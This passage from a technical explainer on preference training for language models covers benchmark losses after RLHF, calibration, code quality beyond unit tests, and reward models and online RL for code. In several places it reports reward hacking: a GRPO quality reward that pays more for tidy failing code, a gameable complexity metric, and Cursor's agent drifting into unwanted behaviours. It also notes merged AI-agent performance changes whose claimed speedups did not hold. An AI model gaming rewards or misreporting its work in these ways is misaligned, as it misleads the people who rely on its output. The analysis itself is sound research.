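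| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the scores after OpenAI tried to reverse these losses. During PPO, it also trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data, using eight pretraining examples for every output the policy generated. This roughly doubled the training time but made little difference to raters' preferences. It fully restored the SQuADv2 score when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the score rose only from 43.7 to 59.9, still below GPT-3's 64.3. On DROP without examples, supervised fine-tuning alone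 cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8, so training on comparisons didn't cause all of the decline.

OpenAI tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Raising beta to 2, a hundred times its usual value, sharply reduced the reward and still didn't fully restore the benchmark scores. The penalty only measures how far the model has moved on the prompts used in PPO, which were customer requests, so it probably does little to protect skills that those requests rarely use. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills.

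Anthropic got a different result without mixing in pretraining text. It applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. The small models got worse, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples. The preference comparisons all came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model may have scored the small models' unfamiliar outputs inaccurately.

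The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement between the two companies. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks let the model choose from a list of answers. SQuADv2, DROP and the translation test require it to write an answer, which loses points if its wording differs from the reference. Anthropic's large models got worse only on TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer. Anthropic notes that RLHF makes outputs less varied, so a model may rarely write in the rigid format a test expects. Some of the measured loss could therefore reflect a change of format rather than a loss of skill. But HellaSwag is multiple choice, and OpenAI's model still lost about three points on it before the repair.

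After RLHF, ChatGLM sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other programs need to read. It also introduced itself as "an AI assistant", although supervised fine-tuning had taught it to say "ChatGLM". A general benchmark would probably miss these problems. Hou and colleagues addressed them by continuing to train on a small number of human-written answers during RLHF.

### Calibration

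A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, based on the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but less well calibrated after post-training. The same report credits post-training with improving factuality, so a model can become more accurate while its probabilities become less informative.

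Answer letters are a narrow test, because the answer to most questions can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead measured confidence in the meaning of an answer. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, then checked whether that group's answer was correct. Their experiments covered trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families.

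Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained ones were not, and they were usually overconfident. Their training had included several stages, so the researchers tried to find which one was responsible by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO added after that. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This is good evidence that DPO harmed calibration in this case, but it comes from a single small model.

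The difference in training objectives helps explain the result. Suppose a pretrained model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Reducing its confidence there would lower its pretraining loss, so pretraining tends to remove such errors. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. Preference training rewards the model for writing high-scoring answers, with no direct penalty for writing them too often.

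The formula for the best policy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the more common answer 1 point higher. At beta 0.5, the best policy gives the more common answer about 95% of the time. If this happens on many such questions, the model's most common answer is still right only 70% of the time, but its confidence has risen to 95%. A developer who samples several answers to detect uncertainty would then see nearly all of them agree, even though the answer is often wrong.

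Poor calibration has causes other than preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. The models were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always correct, even when many of their 50 attempts at a problem gave a different answer.

### New ability or better use of old ability

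Researchers disagree about whether preference training gives a model new abilities or just makes it use abilities it gained in pretraining. The GPT-4 report supports the second view. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained and RLHF versions did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. That comparison leaves out the written exam questions, where training a model to give clear, complete answers might have helped more.

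If worked examples in the prompt let the original model match the trained one, the original model probably already had the ability. Preference training improved Anthropic's large models on benchmarks when the prompt had no examples, but with examples they did about as well as the pretrained models. Examples also closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its preference training. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting.

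Anthropic also found a mathematical pattern that fits this view. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This is what a small change to the policy should produce. If training moves the policy a small distance $d$, reward rises in proportion to $d$. KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it rises in proportion to $d^2$:

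$$\Delta r \propto d, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \propto d^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \propto \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The earlier example with replies A, B and C behaves much the same way. At both values of beta, the policy gains about 1.1 units of reward per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and it only writes replies that the reference model already wrote. Anthropic noticed a similar curve in earlier results for best-of-n, which can't produce anything the original model wouldn't. It suggested using this pattern to separate old behaviours from new skills, but admitted that the distinction might be ill-defined. A small change in probabilities could also, in principle, produce a useful new skill.

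Some results are harder to explain as better use of existing abilities. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored 61% with examples in the prompt, while the final InstructGPT scored 77%. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised the score to 70%, more than half of that gain. PPO also raised the average score across nine tasks in Malik and colleagues' experiments. But offline DPO barely improved EuroLLM's scores on the Danish tests in *CroCo*, even though judged chat quality rose substantially in other experiments.

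Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training raises this to one in two. The ability was already there, but a user who asked once would almost never have seen it. The change adds only about 2.8 to the KL divergence for that prompt, well below the 6 and 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their style tasks. Preference training could therefore add abilities in this practical sense without moving the model far from where it started. But the model has to produce the rare solution during training, and the reward model has to score it higher than the other 999 attempts.

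## Qualities of code that tests do not measure

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The two versions of `fib` described earlier pass the same tests even though one is far slower, and programs that pass can differ in many other ways.

### Two programs that pass

Suppose a shop's website needs a function that finds the order numbers for a customer's email address. This version works:

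```python
def order_ids(db, email):
    q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    r = []
    for x in db.execute(q).fetchall():
        r.append(x[0])
    return r
```

So does this one:

```python
def order_ids(db, email):
    """Return the ids of the orders placed with this email address."""
    rows = db.execute("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
    return [order_id for (order_id,) in rows]
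```

If Ann placed orders 1 and 3, both versions return `[1, 3]` for her address and an empty list for a stranger's. A reviewer would strongly prefer the second. The first pastes the address into the database query, so anyone who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address gets every customer's order numbers. The second sends the address separately, so the database treats it as plain text. The first version also fetches every column and takes the first as the order number, so it would return the wrong data if a colleague reordered the columns. Variable names like `q`, `r` and `x` make these problems harder to spot.

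A careful developer could test for the security hole, because it changes the output for some inputs, but no input would reveal the bad variable names.

| Quality | Code that can pass every test and still fall short | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Variables named `x2` and `tmp3` | Line length and missing documentation, but not whether a name makes sense |
| Maintainability | The same tax rate typed into twelve files | Duplication and the number of branches |
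| Security | A password stored in the source code | Known dangerous patterns |
| Efficiency | Reloading a file on every pass through a loop | Time and memory on chosen inputs |
| Project conventions | A new date library in a project that already has one | Formatting, but rarely overall design |
| Small, targeted edits | A one-line fix that also reformats 400 other lines | The number of changed lines, but not which ones the fix needed |

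These qualities can conflict. For example, faster code is often harder to read. A developer who rewards several qualities therefore has to decide how much each one matters.

### Limits of tests as rewards

Tests are also hard to get for much real code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that someone has to supply them, and that tests written by language models are often brittle or wrong. The code must also run on its own, but most real code depends on other files and libraries. Training on test results therefore favours self-contained exercises. Developers can reward speed by timing the code, but they must control the environment tightly or the timings will be noisy.

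Tests can also be too strict. Many coding benchmarks take their tests from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. OpenAI notes that these tests were written to validate one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions. For instance, a test that expects a particular error message would fail an equally good fix whose message is worded differently.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgements on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects (METR, 2026). According to the news site The Decoder, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

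The AI agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the result shows a fundamental limit on their abilities. But the result does show that a reward based on these tests would have scored many unacceptable contributions as complete successes. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) cites earlier research finding that maintainers look for quality, fit with the project's style and architecture, and test coverage in human contributions.

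### Instructions about style

Some of what reviewers want is specific enough for a program to check. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 30 such instructions in *SWE-IF*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*. They started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a linter (a program that looks for style problems and likely mistakes in code without running it). Nine of the 30 concern coding style, nine logic, six documentation, four error handling and two the choice of library. For example, one limits lines to 79 characters, and another limits each function to two branches.

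The researchers added five relevant instructions to each of 2,195 problems from BigCodeBench (practical programming tasks) and LiveCodeBench (contest problems). They tested 31 models, giving the instructions either all at once or one at a time as requests to edit the code.

Models solved fewer problems when they had to follow the instructions, even though the instructions didn't ask for any change in what the code does. With five instructions at once, the average pass rate fell by 5.85% on the practical tasks and 6.61% on the contest problems. These are relative drops, so a model that solved 50% of the practical tasks without the instructions would solve about 47% with them. The effect varied between models. Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on practical tasks with the five instructions than without them, while o4 mini's pass rate on contest problems fell by 16% when it received the instructions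 one at a time.

The best models followed all five instructions less than half the time when they received them together. Claude 4 Opus led on practical tasks with 46.75%, and GPT 5 led on contest problems with 40.95%. When GPT 5 received the instructions one at a time, it reached 48.51% on practical tasks and 50.14% on contest problems.

Following all five instructions is much harder than following one. Claude 4 Opus followed 85.6% of the individual instructions on practical tasks. If its failures were independent, it would follow all five $0.856^5$, or 46%, of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Most of the leading models had the most trouble with instructions about documentation, while the leading models followed nearly all instructions about error handling.

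These rates make ordinary style requests look harder to follow than they are, because Zhong and colleagues discarded instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time without losing correctness. Newer models have since replaced all the leading models in the test, so the scores only show how models performed in 2025.

Zhong and colleagues then compared the models' scores with their coding ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which are based on more than 800,000 votes. They tried different weighted averages of each model's pass rate and its rate of following a single instruction. A mixture tracked the ratings better than either score alone. For practical tasks, the best weight on instruction following was 40% or 70%, depending on the correlation measure. Alone, instruction following was the better predictor on practical tasks, while the pass rate was better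 on contest problems.

The mixture could never do worse than either score alone, because the researchers picked the weight that gave the highest correlation, and 0 and 1 were among the options. The evidence is therefore the size of the improvement, which they call clear, but it rests on only about 30 models. The ratings also describe whole models, and a model that follows style instructions well may be better in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that voters chose particular answers for their style.

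### Choices in the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices from developers while they worked, whereas LMArena's voters judge code in a chat window. Its free extension for the Visual Studio Code editor suggested two completions from different models, one above the other, and the developer could accept either one or keep typing. The extension randomized their order and showed them only when both were ready, so that the faster model had no advantage.

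Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The researchers ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry model and compared this ranking with those from three coding benchmarks. The correlations were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15, so a model's benchmark rank was almost no help in predicting how often developers chose its code. The correlation with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's coding votes was 0.62.

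With ten models at most, none of these numbers is precise. A true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with all four of them.

Chi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in the tasks, so even if it is real, it doesn't prove that developers were rewarding qualities that tests miss. Algorithm problems, which dominate many benchmarks, made up only 18% of their users' tasks. Win rates changed substantially in 31% of the matchups between models when the researchers compared website and server code with algorithm problems, but in only 7% when they compared Python with other programming languages. A benchmark with more realistic tasks might therefore agree better with developers, even if it still used only tests.

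The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared. In that time, a developer can notice that a completion fits the surrounding code, but can rarely find a security hole or measure speed. Developers also voted only when they accepted a completion, so the data doesn't show how bad the rejected pairs were. However, developers can give credit to code that is slightly wrong but still useful, which a strict test would score as zero.

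### What developers can judge

More time helps developers judge only some qualities of code. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeFavor, a method for training models to choose the better of two programs. They also built a benchmark of program pairs, using tests, a count of processor instructions or a security analyser to determine the right choice for most pairs. To measure how well people choose, they hired 18 software developers and had three judge each pair.

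Three developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes each on a pair, for a total of 23.4 person-minutes. Liu and colleagues estimate that this would cost $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage. At that price, a dataset as large as HelpSteer3-Preference would cost almost $250,000.

The researchers counted a tie as half a correct answer. The last column of the table leaves out ties and shows how often the developers were right when they made a choice.

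| Quality | Accuracy, with ties as half | Ties | Accuracy when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

By the paper's count, the developers failed to solve between 15.1% of tasks (for correctness) and 40.3% (for security). On security, they rarely picked the less secure program, but they usually saw no difference between the two. On efficiency, they nearly always made a choice, and more than a fifth of those choices were wrong. None of the developers reported low confidence in any category.

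The developers' notes suggest that this pattern arose partly because they could check correctness by running the code, while judging efficiency and security took specialist knowledge. Language models, by contrast, judged security better than correctness. The best model in the study chose the correct program only 68.9% of the time, but several models identified the more secure program more than 97% of the time. These are 2024 models, and the security pairs may have been easy for them because GPT-4o had written the fixes. A general programmer's preference is therefore better evidence of correctness, which tests can often measure anyway, than of security, which tests often miss.

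Developers' general preferences were even harder to determine. For each of 309 programming tasks, the researchers also asked three developers which of two programs they would use. They kept only the 145 pairs on which the developers' choices didn't conflict.

Comments in the code can distort these judgements. Liu and colleagues trained models without comments and found that the models became 6% to 10% less accurate at picking the correct program when comments were left in. They suspect that a good comment can make faulty code seem correct.

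### A reward model for several qualities

When tests miss these qualities and human judgements are expensive, developers need another source of comparisons. Paul and colleagues used the history of open-source software. A commit is a saved change to a project, so it provides the code before and after the change. If its message is "fix memory leak", the later version probably uses memory better.

They searched GitHub for commits that changed a single file, using search terms for five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability (treated as one), and security. Classifiers then picked out likely examples, and they kept only the changes that several language models all labeled as having one clear purpose. Finally, a language model wrote a request that the code could plausibly answer, since a reward model needs a prompt.

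The resulting training set has more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. It also includes contest solutions and programs with deliberately inserted bugs. Paul and colleagues used it to train reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt can specify the criterion, so the same model can score a program separately for speed and for readability. A separate benchmark of about 8,900 pairs covers the same criteria and languages.

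The table shows how often four reward models preferred the better program. Guessing would score 50%. Athene-RM-70B had the highest average of the earlier reward models. The next column shows results for a Themis model trained only on pairs about correctness.

| Criterion | Athene-RM-70B | Themis 8B, correctness pairs only | Themis 8B | Themis 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 87.7% | 90.3% | 91.8% | 94.3% |
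| Speed | 67.1% | 58.8% | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Memory use | 77.2% | 70.1% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| Readability and maintainability | 75.5% | 62.3% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Security | 78.3% | 75.6% | 93.3% | 94.6% |

Paul and colleagues say earlier reward models are largely unusable for judging qualities other than correctness, and often do no better than chance. That is too harsh on Athene-RM-70B, but fair for some others. AceCodeRM-32B, which was trained on test results, scored 74% on correctness and between 40% and 58% on the other qualities.

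The two 8-billion-parameter Themis models make a more informative comparison because they share a starting model and training method. Training only on correctness pairs gave nearly the full score for correctness but only 62% for readability and 59% for speed. A reward model that is good at spotting bugs therefore doesn't automatically recognise well-written code. A model trained only on readability pairs scored lower on readability (71%) than the one trained on everything (86%).

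The benchmark probably overstates Themis's lead over earlier models. More than 90% of its readability pairs come from commits that the researchers collected and filtered in much the same way as the training data. The benchmark uses different projects and later dates, which prevents direct overlap, but Themis had still trained on many pairs of the same kind, and the earlier models mostly had not. The paper also tests only how well the models score existing programs, and doesn't use them to train a model that writes code.

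### Whether a merged commit shows a preference

CodeFavor and Themis assume that code usually improves over time, which is reasonable because developers rarely set out to make their code worse. For its benchmark, Themis strengthens the evidence by using only commits from merged pull requests that nobody later reverted, in projects with at least five contributors, so someone with a stake in the project had accepted each change.

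A change can be merged without doing what its author said it did. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes in which AI coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the old code also passed the tests that came with the change, so those tests couldn't have shown an improvement. Nearly half of the changes altered the software's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

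Thirty changes is a small sample, and all of them came from AI agents. The Themis commits date from 2021 or earlier, and their human authors may have measured their changes more carefully. Still, any label taken from a commit message depends on the author's claim being true.

Maintainers also accept code with visible flaws. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of AI-written proposals to reorganise existing code. Many of the merged changes introduced linter warnings, often while removing old ones, and some introduced possible security problems without visible discussion. A maintainer may reasonably accept a new warning in exchange for a larger improvement, but training on a pair that only marks the new version as better would reward the flaw along with the improvement.

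Rejections are even less reliable as evidence. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 proposed fixes from five coding agents. Unmerged fixes often failed tests or were incomplete, but they also often had workflow or timing problems. If a maintainer fixes a bug on Monday, a good fix that arrives on Tuesday will probably go unmerged. A developer who labelled every unmerged change as bad would train the reward model to penalise some good code.

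The newer version may be better than the old one without being good. Sometimes the old code was fine and the requirements changed, so the preference depends on information that the pair doesn't contain. The filters in CodeFavor and Themis should remove some of these cases, but they rely on a language model to interpret the change.

CodeFavor's results suggest that models learn some qualities from commits better than others. Liu and colleagues trained eight models only on pairs derived from commits. All eight scored above 82% on security but between 48.0% and 55.5% on correctness, which is close to guessing. The correctness test used short exercises that look little like commits, which may partly explain the low scores.

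A merge is probably most trustworthy as evidence of readability and adherence to project conventions, because a maintainer knows the project's standards and can judge both by reading the code. Claims about speed and memory need measurement. If both versions of a program run, developers can time them before training and discard pairs that show no improvement.

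## Training code models on preferences and developer behaviour

Most experiments that train code models on preferences don't ask people to compare programs. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) explains that existing methods mainly use unit tests to build preference pairs. A model writes several programs for the same task, and the program in each pair that passes more tests becomes the preferred output. These experiments can show how well a training method works on code, but they provide no evidence about what developers like.

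### Test results as preferences

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with DPO on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. For PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO on CodeContests, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect program from the dataset. In an iterative version of DPO, the model wrote new programs and the tests labelled them.

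The table shows results for Code Llama 34B. The APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers used the public tests to choose ten to run on the hidden tests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
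| DPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

DPO scored zero because the model wrote many meaningless snippets after one pass through the data. Xu and colleagues argue that DPO can satisfy its loss by moving probability to outputs that appear in none of the training pairs. In their simplest example, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the only training pair compares them. DPO can reach a perfect loss with 10% on the preferred answer, nothing on the rejected one and 90% on a third answer that the reference model would never write. PPO's KL penalty rules this out.

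However, PPO's lead depended heavily on its settings. With a batch size of 64 and no other refinements, PPO lowered the introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. PPO also did not beat supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model. DPO has done better in more recent work. When Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to check answers to mathematics problems, DPO with newly generated outputs did as well as GRPO.

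### Starting from a tuned model

Developers rarely start preference training from a raw pretrained model. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) tested how much the starting point matters, using the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The study compared DPO with BoNBoN, which trains a model to reproduce the results of best-of-n sampling without drawing n outputs each time. In BoNBoN, the model learns to imitate the best outputs, and a preference loss contrasts the best with the worst.

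Each model generated its own training data, between 31,000 and 73,000 preference pairs per dataset. For correctness, the researchers ran the model's programs and paired a working program with a failing one. For quality, they used separate prompts for readability, style, efficiency, explanation and instruction following. No person chose between the programs. Every run began with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs.

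The table shows results for the models that were already instruction-tuned. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, and the scores are the percentage solved on the first attempt. GPT-3.5 rated quality out of 10.

| Model | HumanEval before | After DPO | After BoNBoN | Quality before | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
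| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Code Llama 7B | 39.0 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 72.0 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

Only one of the ten HumanEval scores rose, by two problems, and six fell. On quality, Llama 3 clearly improved, Code Llama got worse, and the other three models barely changed. The gains were most consistent in a separate efficiency test, where eight of the ten scores rose, by at most 3.6 points.

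Pretrained models improved more, but they started from a much lower level. DPO training raised the pretrained Llama 3's HumanEval score from 37.2% to 53.0%. Well over half of that gain came from the initial fine-tuning, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 already scored 61.0% without this training. The paper's largest improvement in quality was 75%, for the pretrained Code Llama, whose score rose from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10.

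The quality scores are also rough. On 200 problems, GPT-3.5's ratings had a kappa of only 0.38 with a human annotator's when the researchers counted ratings within one point as agreement. The paper's overall counts are unreliable too, since its summary reports improvement in 51% of functional cases for tuned models, but its results section reports 15.8%.

### When imitation is enough

In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning often produced much of the improvement. In *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation*, Yin, Ni and Yang (2026) proposed a rule for when DPO improves on it. If a program can confirm that an answer is as good as possible, as with correctness, fine-tuning on good answers should be enough. If a better answer may always exist, as with speed, DPO should help after fine-tuning because it doesn't limit the model to imitating the example.

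The researchers tested this on six preferences, and despite the paper's title, software created every pair. They collected 120,833 solutions to 4,500 APPS problems, all of which passed the tests. People wrote some of the solutions, and models with 32 to 34 billion parameters wrote the rest. For speed, for example, they paired the solution to a problem that used the fewest processor instructions with the one that used the most. They then trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

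The table averages the paper's results over the six models. The security row gives the percentage of secure outputs on a separate benchmark. The other rows give the percentage of 500 problems for which at least one of five programs passed every test and met that row's criterion, such as being faster than a reference solution.

| Preference | Source of the pairs | Original | Imitation | DPO | Imitation, then DPO |
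|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Test results | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Security | Deliberately inserted vulnerabilities | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 |
| No linter warnings | Pylint, a linter | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Speed | Processor instructions | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Low complexity | Number of paths through the code | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Short code | Number of tokens | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 |

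Imitation beat DPO alone on all six preferences. Adding DPO after imitation made little difference to security and lowered the scores for correctness and linter warnings, as the rule predicts.

The evidence for the other half of the rule is weaker. Yin and colleagues conclude that imitation followed by DPO works best for speed, complexity and length, but on average the combination beat imitation alone on length only, by 0.4 points. It looks better among programs that passed the tests, where adding DPO raised the share that were faster than the reference from 83.6% to 86.2%, and the share that were shorter from 92.6% to 96.0%. DPO seems to strengthen the preference for faster, shorter code but reduce the number of programs that work.

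Imitation also had an advantage in this experiment because many of the example programs came from people or much larger models, and imitating them could pass on some of their skill. DPO, by contrast, learns little from outputs that the reference model would almost never write.

Ten professional engineers compared 702 generated programs with reference solutions to check whether the measurements matched human judgement. They agreed with the complexity measure 94.6% of the time and with the length measure 96.0%. The first version of the study, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), lacked this check.

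Those percentages are less impressive than they sound because the engineers judged the generated program simpler in 90% of cases and more concise in 86%. A measure that always picked the generated program would have matched their verdicts just as often. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.68 for complexity and 0.83 for length, which is still good. But the engineers judged only simplicity and concision, not which program they would rather maintain.

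The complexity measure may have unintentionally rewarded unstructured code. It counts independent paths through the code, so any function scores at least 1, yet the preferred programs in the training data averaged 0.55. This is probably because Radon, the tool that calculated the scores, measures only functions and classes, and many of these programs had neither. A model could then lower its complexity score by putting all its code in one unstructured script, which may be fine for a contest problem but would be bad practice in a large project.

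### Code quality as a reward

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, also let programs judge quality, but then asked people to compare the results. They combined several analysis tools into a library that looks for problems such as unused code, weak encryption and missing documentation. Each problem has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to $W$, the quality score is

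$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

A program with no problems gets a quality score of 1, and one with a single medium problem (weight 2.5) gets 0.29. The quality score made up 50% of the total reward, the share of tests passed 30%, and correct formatting 20%.

The researchers trained three small models with GRPO on 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated. They trained each model once with the quality score and once without it. The table compares the two versions on new problems, on scales from 0 to 1.

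| Model | Quality, without the quality reward | Quality, with it | Correctness, without it | Correctness, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Human annotators then saw pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. They picked the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, so the higher score corresponded to a difference people could see. But the quality-trained model was also correct more often, which may have influenced the annotators, and they did not compare solutions from the Llama or OLMo models.

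The paper concludes that quality improved without loss of correctness, but OLMo's correctness fell by more than a quarter. The reward weights could explain this. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has no quality problems earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. One that passes every test but has a single medium problem earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. A model that struggles to solve the tasks can therefore earn a higher reward by writing tidy code than by writing code that works. Counting quality only when a program passes its tests would remove this incentive.

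Preferences can also shape the explanation that comes with the code. In *DPO-F+*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain bugs to programmers. They labelled an explanation as preferred if the corrected code passed its tests and GPT-4 rated the explanation at least 4.0 on average for qualities such as clarity and completeness. People reviewed only 100 cases.

The method, which also takes into account how much better one explanation is than another, solved 5.71 percentage points more of the novice tasks than the starting model and 3.30 points more than ordinary DPO. The original training programs covered only three beginner problems. On the harder SWE-bench Lite, the method solved five more of the 300 problems than ordinary DPO, a lead of 1.67 points.

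### When to show a suggestion

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses developers' behaviour as the reward. Its Tab model tries to predict a developer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and the developer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets a large number of reactions from developers without hiring raters.

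A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

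If the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15 and is worth showing. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The threshold is 25%, and rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise it to 40%. Without a penalty for rejection, even a suggestion with a very small chance of acceptance would have a higher expected reward than showing nothing.

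Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere. Cursor uses no reward model, because the developer's response supplies the reward directly. It also has no separate filter to hide weak suggestions, like the one GitHub Copilot reportedly used in 2022. Training needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects data for the next step. The release and data collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours.

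The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing fewer that they didn't want. That would be stronger evidence of improvement than the accept rate alone, which a model could raise by suggesting only closing brackets. The figures don't measure whether the accepted suggestions became shorter or more obvious.

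### Training an agent on live use

Composer, Cursor's model for longer tasks, can search a project, run commands and edit many files. It learns mainly in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, and additional rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor added some rewards during training as unwanted behaviours appeared. At one point the model started leaving long reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

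Cursor also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it magnified small differences in behaviour between equally correct attempts.

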